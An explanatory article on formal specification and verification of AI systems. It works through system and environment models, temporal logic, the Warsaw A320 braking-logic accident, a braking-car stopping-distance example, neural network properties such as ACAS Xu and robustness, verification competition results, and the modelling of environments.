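# Formal specification of AI systems and their operating environment for safety verification

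## What a formal safety analysis takes as input

A formal specification describes what a system must do in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Engineers write one so that they can prove things about the system as well as test it. A proof covers every case the mathematics describes, which for a controller that reads its sensors many times a second is far more than anyone could test. The specification languages, proof techniques and supporting software are together called formal methods. Chip designers use them routinely, and programmers use them to look for bugs and security holes.

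Researchers have more recently begun extending these methods to systems with learned parts, especially neural networks. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes the aim as AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically stated requirements. Proofs apply only to mathematical objects, so proving that a car is safe on a road first requires mathematical models of the car and the road and an exact definition of "safe". The proof will not detect mistakes in the models or the definition.

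### The verification question

Seshia and colleagues list three inputs to formal verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property φ. The question is whether S, running in E, satisfies φ. In symbols:

S ∥ E ⊨ φ

where ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies".

Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera feeds images to a neural network, the network detects obstacles ahead, and a controller applies the brakes. S is a model of the camera, network, controller and vehicle. E covers the road, other vehicles, pedestrians and the driver, who sits inside the car but is not part of what the engineers are building. φ can be the property that the car never reaches an obstacle while it is still moving.

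A verification tool returns "yes" or "no", unless it runs out of time or memory first. "Yes" means that every history the two models allow satisfies φ, and some tools supply a proof. "No" normally comes with a counterexample, a single history in which φ fails, traced step by step from the starting state to the collision. Engineers often find the counterexample more useful than a proof because it gives them something to diagnose. The controller may have a bug, E may permit something absurd, such as a pedestrian moving at 200 km/h, or φ may forbid something harmless. Faster computers will not entirely prevent tools from running out of time or memory, because no algorithm can settle the question for every model that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching.

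Whether a "yes" holds on a real road depends on E. If E is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real surroundings can show and possibly more, then a "yes" for the model also holds on the road, provided that S over-approximates the car's behaviour in the same way. A "no" may be a false alarm about something that could never happen. If E leaves out a behaviour that does occur, the "yes" does not cover what the car does then. Making E very loose is the cautious choice, but Seshia and colleagues point out that an environment model for driving with too few constraints produces so many spurious counterexamples that verification becomes useless.

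### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is one possible history of the system and its environment, written as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. For the braking car, a state might record the gap to the nearest obstacle, the car's speed, whether the network is reporting an obstacle and whether the brakes are on, with a new state every tenth of a second. Each trace either satisfies a property φ or violates it, and S ∥ E ⊨ φ means that every trace S and E can jointly produce satisfies φ.

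Engineers usually write such properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about traces. It combines statements about a single state, such as "speed > 0", with operators that range over time. Three of these operators appear most often.

| Operator | Holds at a given step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p holds one step later | If the controller commands braking, the brake valve is open at the next step |
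| always p | p holds at that step and at every later one | The car is never both moving and touching an obstacle |
| eventually p | p holds at that step or at some later one | The car comes to a stop |

The operators can be nested, and their order changes the meaning. "Always eventually the camera passes its self-test" means that however long the car has been running, there is another passed test still to come, though the camera may fail in between. "Eventually always the camera passes its self-test" means that from some moment on it never fails again. The two sound similar in English, which is a good reason to write specifications in a formal language.

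The two basic kinds of trace property are safety and liveness. A safety property is one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. For example, a trace violates "always not (gap = 0 and speed > 0)" once the car hits something, and no continuation can undo that. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "eventually the car reaches its destination". No finite prefix of a trace can violate this property, because a car that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive later. A counterexample therefore has to be an infinite trace, typically one that enters a loop and never leaves it.

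A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the safety property, so a useful specification nearly always requires progress too. Adding a deadline turns a progress requirement into a safety property. For example, "the car arrives within two hours" is a safety property because a violation can be observed as soon as the two hours have passed.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

So far φ could be about anything, such as pedestrians or the voltage on a wire. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, software researchers who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, thought this looseness did real damage. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had sorted out basic matters such as who controls what. Their account became a standard one in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system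 is for. *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000) condensed it.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts by separating the machine, which the developers build, from the environment, the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. The boundary depends on what is being built, so for someone writing an operating system kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. The machine and the environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both, such as a sensor switching on or a motor starting.

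A requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world, and it can usually be stated without mentioning the machine at all. A specification is a precise statement of what the machine must do at its interface with the world. These are different things, and what connects them is a set of assumptions about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. Jackson writes the connection as E, S ⊢ R, with E for the assumptions and S for the specification. Both letters already have a job here as names of models, so write W for the assumptions and Spec for the specification:

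W, Spec ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means the right-hand side can be deduced from the left. Jackson insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. If the argument uses some fact about tyres, visitors or hydraulics, that fact goes into W, where people can see and dispute it.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through a small example, the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments and that anyone who has paid can enter. Five kinds of event matter: visitors insert coins, push the barrier to a halfway position, and enter as the barrier completes its swing, while the machine locks and unlocks the barrier. All of these events are shared with the machine except entry, which it cannot detect.

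By their rules, a requirement counts as a specification only if it mentions nothing but shared phenomena, constrains only what the machine directly controls, and refers only to the past and present. "Entries never exceed payments" breaks all three rules because the machine cannot detect entries, it cannot make anyone pay, and the condition has to hold after each event, not just before it.

The repair goes through facts about the turnstile.

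1. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. So the number of entries never exceeds the number of pushes, and it is enough to keep pushes from exceeding coins.
2. The machine does not control pushes either, but it does control the lock. If lock and unlock signals alternate, starting with an unlock, a visitor can push only between an unlock and the next lock.
3. So the machine must keep the signals alternating, must never unlock a locked barrier while pushes equal coins, and must lock an unlocked barrier once a push has used up the last coin, before anyone can push again.

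Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 before the next push. The machine must therefore send the lock signal within 760 milliseconds of the push. This deadline comes entirely from the environment, not from anything the customer asked for. If the damper wears out and the interval falls to 500 milliseconds, software that meets its specification can still let someone in without paying.

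The other requirement shrinks along the way. Taken strictly, no machine can ensure that everyone who has paid gets in, because a queue or a police cordon may be in the way. Jackson and Zave settle for a machine that does not itself prevent entry, and they add a limit of 250 milliseconds for unlocking after payment. (They classify the timed obligations to lock and unlock as liveness. On the definition given above a deadline makes them safety properties, and the difference matters later on, when somebody wants to detect a violation in a running system.)

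Jackson also requires a designation for each basic term in W, Spec and R, meaning a rule for recognising the thing it names in the world. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. Nobody had defined what "valve shut" referred to. The term "obstacle" in a formula about a car needs a designation too. Jackson argues that however good the logic is, the conclusion can be no more accurate than the match between the terms and the things they name.

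Software engineers are responsible for proving that the program S meets Spec. A separate proof, that W and Spec entail R, needs people who know about roads, runways or turnstiles. An analyst who takes R itself as φ and writes W into the environment model E does both proofs at once.

### When an assumption is false

If W is false, a derivation of R from W and Spec is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to believe R. R may still hold by luck, or it may fail even though every component does exactly what its designers specified. The proof can't show which, because it assumes W is true. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), distinguishes proving something about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is right, which is an empirical job.

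The example that requirements engineers like to use is an aircraft that could not engage reverse thrust, the redirection of engine thrust that helps to slow it after landing. Godfrey and colleagues write it out in four lines:

- R: the aircraft can engage reverse thrust if and only if it is moving on the runway.
- W₁: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W₂: the wheel sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
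- Spec: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses.

The derivation is valid, since replacing "receives pulses" with "wheels are turning", and that with "moving on the runway", turns Spec into R. But W₁ is false when an aircraft aquaplanes on a flooded runway, because its tyres slide on a film of water without turning. The software then receives no pulses and, as Spec requires, blocks reverse thrust while the aircraft is still moving fast down the runway.

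The accident behind the story happened on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests only that the accident "might have resulted" from the wheel-rotation assumption. This caution is justified because the actual logic was more complicated, as set out in Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to reduce lift, would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or if the wheels on both were turning at more than 72 knots. Reverse thrust depended only on the shock absorbers, each of which took a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress.

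The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the pilots had been asking for full reverse thrust for about five seconds and had no way to override the lock-out. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

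So the false assumption was closer to "an aircraft that has landed is pressing firmly on both main gears" than to anything about wheels, although aquaplaning made matters worse. It was also only part of the cause. The Main Commission primarily blamed the crew's decision to land with a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots when they could still have gone around. It listed the design of the braking logic as another factor that affected their actions, and it recommended that the manufacturer investigate an emergency way of using spoilers and reversers regardless of the aircraft's logic. However, the logic was there to stop these devices from deploying in the air, and any way around it weakens that protection.

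Ordinary conditions can also break an assumption. Van Lamsweerde describes an electronic handbrake that should release when, and only when, the driver wants to pull away. The software cannot detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens because somebody pressed the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning can switch on and speed up the engine, which releases the brake even if the driver doesn't want to pull away. Van Lamsweerde advises negating each assumption and working backwards to conditions that would make the negation true. If a condition is both likely and serious, as this one is, the requirements or assumptions have to change. In this case, adding a dedicated release button would be enough.

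### The braking car

The same analysis applied to the emergency braking system shows where a number in its specification comes from. Treat the camera network as the machine, so that brakes, tyres and road all count as its environment. The requirement R is that the car does not reach an obstacle while moving. Let W consist of these assumptions:

- the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or less;
- the obstacle stands still, and it is already in the car's path when the car is far enough away to stop;
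- full braking begins at most 0.5 s after the network reports the obstacle;
- from then on the car slows by at least 8 m/s every second, a deceleration of 8 m/s².

With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance the car needs is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

Spec is therefore that the network reports every obstacle in the car's path by the time the car is 35 metres away from it. This distance leaves no margin. If the car is travelling at top speed and every other assumption is only just met, it stops with its bumper at the obstacle.

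If rain limits the car's deceleration to 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 50 metres and the total stopping distance rises to 60 metres. The unchanged network still meets its specification, but W and Spec together no longer entail R. The traces below show the same car in dry and wet conditions, with a report at exactly 35 metres.

| Time since report | Dry road: gap, speed | Wet road: gap, speed |
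|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35 m, 20 m/s | 35 m, 20 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 25 m, 20 m/s | 25 m, 20 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 16 m, 16 m/s | 15.5 m, 18 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 9 m, 12 m/s | 7 m, 16 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 4 m, 8 m/s | collision at 1.96 s, at 14.1 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 1 m, 4 m/s | |
| 3.0 s | 0 m, stopped | |

The right-hand column, with an impact at about 51 km/h, is the kind of counterexample a verification tool would return if E allowed wet roads. If E contained only dry roads, the tool would return "yes", which would be correct for that model.

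When the entailment fails, Godfrey and colleagues see three ways to restore it: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the specification here means requiring reports at 60 metres, which a given camera may not be able to deliver. It could also mean requiring the controller to keep the car below 14.8 m/s on wet roads, so that 35 metres is enough again. Strengthening the assumptions means declaring that the car drives only on dry roads, so someone has to keep it parked when it rains. Weakening the requirement would mean accepting some collisions, which a developer is unlikely to propose.

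Even for a dry road, "the network reports every obstacle by 35 metres" is not yet a proper specification by Jackson and Zave's rules, because the network receives pixels and nobody has an exact definition of which arrays of pixels show an obstacle. The controller's requirement, "whenever the network reports an obstacle, begin full braking within 0.5 s", avoids this problem because it refers only to signals at the controller's own interface.

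### Verification, synthesis and monitoring

A specification as exact as the controller's can be used in verification, synthesis and monitoring. In verification, a tool checks whether all traces of an existing controller satisfy the formula. In synthesis, engineers have only the formula and the environment model, and an algorithm searches for a controller whose every trace satisfies the formula, whatever the environment does within the limits of E. Seshia and colleagues count synthesis among the ways to make a system correct by construction. In monitoring, a small program evaluates the formula on a single trace while the car is driving. The monitor can report a violation of a safety property at the step where it occurs, but it can never report a violation of a liveness property, because the good event could still happen later. It can also check W if the car has sensors for the quantities involved.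 If the tyres start to slip at 5 m/s² during ordinary driving, the assumption of 8 m/s² no longer holds, and the car can slow down before there is anything in its path.

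## Functional specifications for learned components

The braking car's camera network, unlike its controller, has no exact specification of what it should report. Engineers can still make precise statements about it. They can prove that its outputs satisfy a condition over some region of inputs, prove that small changes to an input do not change its output, estimate how often it errs, or list labelled examples. People call all of these specifications, but a network can meet one and badly fail another.

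### Conditions on a region of inputs

A trained network without memory computes a fixed function f. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), write the standard specification for such a function with a precondition P and a postcondition Q:

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

P defines a region of inputs, and Q describes the outputs allowed there. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a narrower definition in which Q depends only on the output.

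The classic example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of a prototype.

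Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet, the direction θ of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the same line, and the speeds of both aircraft in feet per second. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

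In words, property φ₃ is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960
⇒ score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

Angles are in radians and run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 means the intruder's heading is within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite.

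To prove φ₃, the Reluplex tool searches for an input that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition. Each network contains 300 ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once each node is fixed to one of these two behaviors, the problem becomes a set of linear constraints, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex therefore postpones the choice, repairs nodes whose values are inconsistent, and tries both cases only for nodes that need repeated repair. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ this way for all 42 networks they tried, in just under eight hours in total. They left out three networks that apply when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another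 minute.

The proof covers less than the property's wording suggests. φ₃ guarantees that the network advises a turn, but not that the turn prevents a collision. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart, and even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second. φ₃ also allows the advice to switch from left to right at the next reading. The formula excludes a heading of −3.12 radians, even though it is as close to head-on as 3.12.

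Failures need interpretation too. Property φ₂ required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Property φ₈ failed on the one network tested, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The tool returned the same kind of answer both times, so deciding whether the network or the formula was wrong required knowledge of collision avoidance.

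Some useful properties compare a component's outputs on two inputs. Seshia, Desai and colleagues give the example of a network that approves loans. If two applicants differ only in income and the network approves the poorer one, it should also approve the richer one. This property, called monotonicity, can be proved without deciding who deserves a loan, but a network that rejects every applicant also satisfies it.

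### Robustness to small and to meaningful changes

Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius ε, if

for every x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x₀)

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image the condition covers every way of changing each pixel by at most ε. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits this into the S ∥ E ⊨ φ scheme by treating the network alone as the system S.

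Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, they found an input within 0.05 that changed the advisory, and they proved that there was none within 0.025. At three others, the advisory held throughout a radius of 0.1. A single radius for the whole network would therefore be too strict at some points and too lax at others.

The formula doesn't require label(x₀) to be correct, so a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a postbox is still locally robust. It also covers only the neighbourhood of x₀. Requiring the same of every x₀ would be too strong, because a long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road. If no tiny change may alter the label, these two pictures and all others must get the same label. Katz and colleagues avoid this in their global version by requiring only that nearby inputs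 receive similar scores. Their method runs two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLU nodes, and it succeeded only on small networks.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two images should produce the same output. At dusk, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the background by less than ε in every pixel, so robustness requires the same output with and without the pedestrian. A passing cloud changes every pixel by far more than ε, but the output should stay the same.

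Seshia, Desai and colleagues propose measuring similarity between scenes instead. Let s describe a scene (who is where, how bright it is) and let R be a renderer that turns it into an image. The requirement becomes

for all s, s′: s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The simplest model of lighting adds the same amount b to every pixel. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, but this change has only one degree of freedom, so a verifier can often allow a much larger b than ε. Real lighting also creates shadows, glare and reflections off wet roads, and the guarantee doesn't cover any of these effects that R cannot produce.

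### Error rates and labelled examples

An error bound has the form Pr[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ p, where the input x and the correct answer y are drawn from a distribution D. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 test images drawn independently from D, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on D is at most about 0.1%, because a network with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 3,000 images right.

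At ten images a second, an error rate of 0.1% still allows 36 mistakes an hour. Scattered mistakes will hardly affect the car, since each lasts a tenth of a second, but 36 in a row, perhaps because a child is wearing something unusual, would make the network wrong for 3.6 seconds. The bound permits both cases. It also no longer applies when the images stop coming from the distribution D, for instance in the first snow of the year. Seshia, Desai and colleagues treat this distributional assumption as a separate specification and suggest writing it in a probabilistic programming language.

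Labelled examples are often the only specification a network has, as Seshia and colleagues observe. A list of examples gives the right answer only for the inputs on the list. Researchers extend it by proving local robustness around each example, so that the label also applies to a small neighbourhood. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. A newly written 1 can easily be further from the nearest training example than a doctored image that the network misreads as an 8. Any neighbourhood big enough to include the new digit would then also include the doctored one, and the robustness proof would fail. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls data used as a specification "extremely overfitted",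 which seems fair.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex, and an annual competition measures their progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets in that track and eight teams, one of which withdrew.

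| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability throughout a region of states |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for reworded sentences |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Conditions on the advisory, such as φ₃ |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Same label after a slight camera movement |
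| Image generator joined to a distance predictor | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Predicted distance close to the requested one |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Local robustness, with one to all pixels changing |

The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It computes upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. These bounds over-approximate the outputs the network can produce. If they are too loose to settle whether the property holds, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and tries again. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally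 took days.

A score of 94% partly reflects the choice of problems, because people choose problems that tools have some hope of solving. The transformer problems use networks cut down to two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The indoor cameras move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Robustness also remains difficult to achieve, even in networks trained specifically for it. One such network classified 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 66.0%, at a radius of 2/255 of the brightness range.

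The sentence problems come closest to everyday language. They start from questions, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated rewordings of them. A language model turns each version into a list of numbers. For each question, the verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer at every point in the smallest box containing those lists. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box.

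Until this year, the competition's specification language could not express a property relating two networks or two runs of one network. Some designers worked around its limits by building part of the property into the network. Version 2.0 removes this limit, and every problem set in the main track is now available in it.

The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded numbers, so when a property barely holds, the answer can depend on which software runs the network. For large networks, the tool NNV can fall back on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

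### The argument that perception cannot be specified

None of these proofs shows that a network recognises pedestrians. There is an argument that no proof could:

1. To prove a component correct, one needs a formula over its inputs and outputs that separates right outputs from wrong ones.
2. A camera network receives pixels, and its output is right if it reports a pedestrian exactly when the image shows one.
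3. The formula therefore needs a predicate Ped(x) that is true of exactly those arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian.
4. Nobody can write Ped(x).
5. So nobody can prove that the network is correct.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Seshia and colleagues call such a definition extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Geng and colleagues give a good reason to believe them, which is that writing the specification by hand would be no easier than programming a solution to the recognition problem directly. Anyone who had Ped(x) could run it in place of the network. A person and a life-size photograph of a person can also produce the same pixels, so the image alone doesn't always determine whether a pedestrian is present.

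One way around premise 3 is to use images whose contents are known in advance. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues propose building specifications for perception from the simulators that developers already use for training. A simulator places the pedestrian before it draws the image, so a specification can define "pedestrian" in terms of the simulator's variables. The image generator in the competition does this on a small scale. It draws a car at a requested distance, and the verifier checks that the predictor returns roughly that distance. The weakness of this approach is that results for generated images may not hold for real ones.

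Seshia and colleagues accept that the component may have no full specification and reject the idea that engineers must start with one. They would first specify the whole closed loop of car, camera, network, controller and surroundings. For the braking system this gives

always (the car is moving ⇒ its distance to every object is greater than Δ)

which mentions positions and speeds but no pixels. Engineers then work back from it to constraints on the network, and algorithms can do part of this (see "Contracts between learned and conventional components"). The 35-metre reporting distance for the braking car is a constraint of this kind. Working backwards also shows which mistakes matter. Taking a pedestrian for a cyclist is harmless if the car brakes for both, and so is missing someone 200 metres away if the network reports them in time.

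I think of this as a reply to the conclusion more than to premise 4.

The derived constraints don't completely specify the network, as Seshia, Desai and colleagues concede when they describe them as guidance on where to look for counterexamples. Part of the difficulty also moves from φ to the environment model E. A tool can't work out what the network will report unless E describes how streets, weather and clothing turn into images. If E allows any image for any street, the tool will always find a collision.

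The reply also needs a system-level property that somebody can write down. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, point out that "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels carry too little meaning, so a robot's developers may be unable to write a useful specification at either level. Consider a robot that helps frail people out of bed. A ban on contact would stop it from doing its job. A limit on contact force would let it leave someone stranded halfway. A deadline for finishing might make it carry on after the person has asked it to stop. Each of these rules is precise, and engineers can use the force limit to derive how accurately the robot must locate an arm, just as they did with the 35 metres. But the rules together don't amount to "do not harm", and engineers can't derive constraints for the harms that the rules miss.

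Zheng and colleagues suggest giving the parts of a robot a shared symbolic description of the scene, such as a graph of objects and their relations. This makes it easier to state rules for planning. But a network still has to build the graph from pixels, and premise 4 applies to that step.

The loan network also fails the test, but only because its goal is hard to state. Its inputs, such as income, have agreed meanings. One definition of fairness requires similar decisions for similar applicants, and another requires equal approval rates across groups. If incomes differ between the groups, a lender who treats equal incomes equally will usually violate the second. Starting at the system level doesn't help to choose between the two definitions, because the network is the whole system and there is no larger loop to specify first.

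### Scores and ranked rules

Where a system-level property exists, engineers often want to know how close a run came to breaking it. A run either satisfies an ordinary temporal logic formula or doesn't. Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to quantities that vary over time, such as distance, and also gives each run a score. For "always distance above 2 m", the score is the smallest value of (distance − 2) during the run. A run whose minimum distance is 3.5 m scores 1.5, and one that dips to 1.2 m scores −0.8. The run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

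Larger formulas get their scores from their parts:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| not p | the score of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | the lower of the two scores |
| p or q | the higher of the two scores |
| always p | the lowest score of p at any time |
| eventually p | the highest score of p at any time |

Scores make it easier to search for failures. If 1,000 simulated runs all pass a Boolean test, the results don't show where to look next. With scores, an optimiser can start from a run that scored only 0.2 and adjust the traffic until the score turns negative. But Seshia and colleagues note that Boolean specifications are easier to combine.

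The braking property shows a problem with combining scores. "If the car is moving, the distance is above 2 m" is equivalent to "the car is not moving or the distance is above 2 m", so its score is the higher of a number in metres per second and a number in metres, and the size of the result depends on the units. The score also ignores duration. A car that comes within 3.5 m of a cyclist for an instant gets the same score of 1.5 as one that follows at 3.5 m for an hour.

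Machine learning usually combines all objectives into a single reward. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 1,000 for a collision, a collision that lets it travel an extra 1,001 metres increases its total reward. Seshia and colleagues mention rulebooks as an alternative. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each with a measure of how badly a run violates it. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. If avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, no amount of progress can make up for a collision.

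Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, stay out of the oncoming lane and arrive on time. Overtaking puts the car 12 metres into the oncoming lane. Waiting breaks only the lowest rule, so it ranks above overtaking however long the van stays there. Swapping the lower two rules gets the car moving, but then it will also cross the line to save two seconds. An exception for blocked lanes would work better than either ranking. Developers can also leave two rules unranked, but then the rulebook leaves some pairs of runs unordered, and something outside it has to choose between them.

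### Mining specifications from data

Someone still has to choose the 2-metre threshold. Specification mining infers a specification from recorded behaviour or other evidence. In a simple version, engineers fix the form "always distance above c" and look for the largest c that fits the records. If three careful drivers came no closer than 3.5, 2.8 and 4.1 metres, any c below 2.8 fits. Adding one tailgater to the records might lower that limit to 0.9. The mined number describes what these drivers did and doesn't establish that the distance is safe.

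Seshia and colleagues recommend mining specifications partly for perception, where a specification need not be exact or even readable by people. They also suggest using mining to infer people's intentions from demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues discuss using language models to turn written requirements into test scenarios, with symbolic rules to catch impossible scenarios. "Checking that a specification says what was meant" covers translation into logic.

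Specifications can also come from older software. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) starts from several conventional algorithms that already do the network's job and allows any output that matches at least one of them. Using several avoids copying the flaws of a single algorithm into the specification, but a network that improves on all of them can violate the specification.

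Geng and colleagues derive specifications from the network's own activations. For each digit, they record which neurons are active and which are inactive for nearly all training images of that digit. This pattern serves as the precondition, so every input that produces the pattern for 1 must be labelled 1. A verifier can prove this, and the proved patterns covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images, compared with 0% for neighbourhoods of the training images.

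Stricter patterns match fewer images of other digits but also miss more images of the intended digit. When Geng and colleagues included only neurons that behaved identically for every training image of a zero, the pattern matched 967 of the 980 test zeros and 20 images of other digits. When they also included neurons that behaved identically for 99% of those training images, the pattern became stricter and matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit.

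These patterns cover far more new images than pixel neighbourhoods do, but they depend on what the network has already learned. If a camera network has learned to mistake people pushing bicycles for cyclists, images of those people will probably produce the "cyclist" pattern, and the proof that every image with this pattern is labelled "cyclist" will still succeed.

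## Models of the operating environment

If engineers specify the whole braking system instead of the camera network, the environment model E has to cover streets, weather and people, and how they all look to a camera. Seshia and colleagues contrast this with the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, where the environment can affect the system only through a well-defined interface. They name three difficulties for a car in traffic. Developers can't list every variable that matters, they have to model people, and they struggle to choose the right fidelity, since a loose model produces false alarms and a detailed one needs facts that nobody has.

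### Nondeterministic models

A nondeterministic model specifies what can happen next without giving probabilities. For a pedestrian, it might allow a move of up to 0.3 metres in any direction every tenth of a second. This covers standing still, jogging and turning back halfway, without requiring data on how often people do each.

Such a model is useful because over-approximation is sound. The argument has two premises:

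1. Every trace that the real car can produce on the real street is also a trace of S ∥ E.
2. Every trace of S ∥ E satisfies φ.

Every real trace therefore satisfies φ, as do the extra traces in the model. The argument works for liveness as well as safety, since both are conditions on individual traces. It fails for claims that something is possible, such as reaching the destination, because the only model traces that do so may be extra ones.

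A tool can prove premise 2, but premise 1 is a claim about the world, and unknown variables can make it false. If E has no variable for the grip of the road, none of its traces contains a skid, even if its pedestrians can move in any way. Seshia and colleagues suggest using an algorithm to find the weakest assumptions about the environment that guarantee φ, preferably ones that the car's sensors can check. For the braking car, the algorithm might return "full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s²", and nobody would have to list rain, ice, wet leaves and worn tyres. In 2020 they described this approach as feasible in very simple cases but far from practical.

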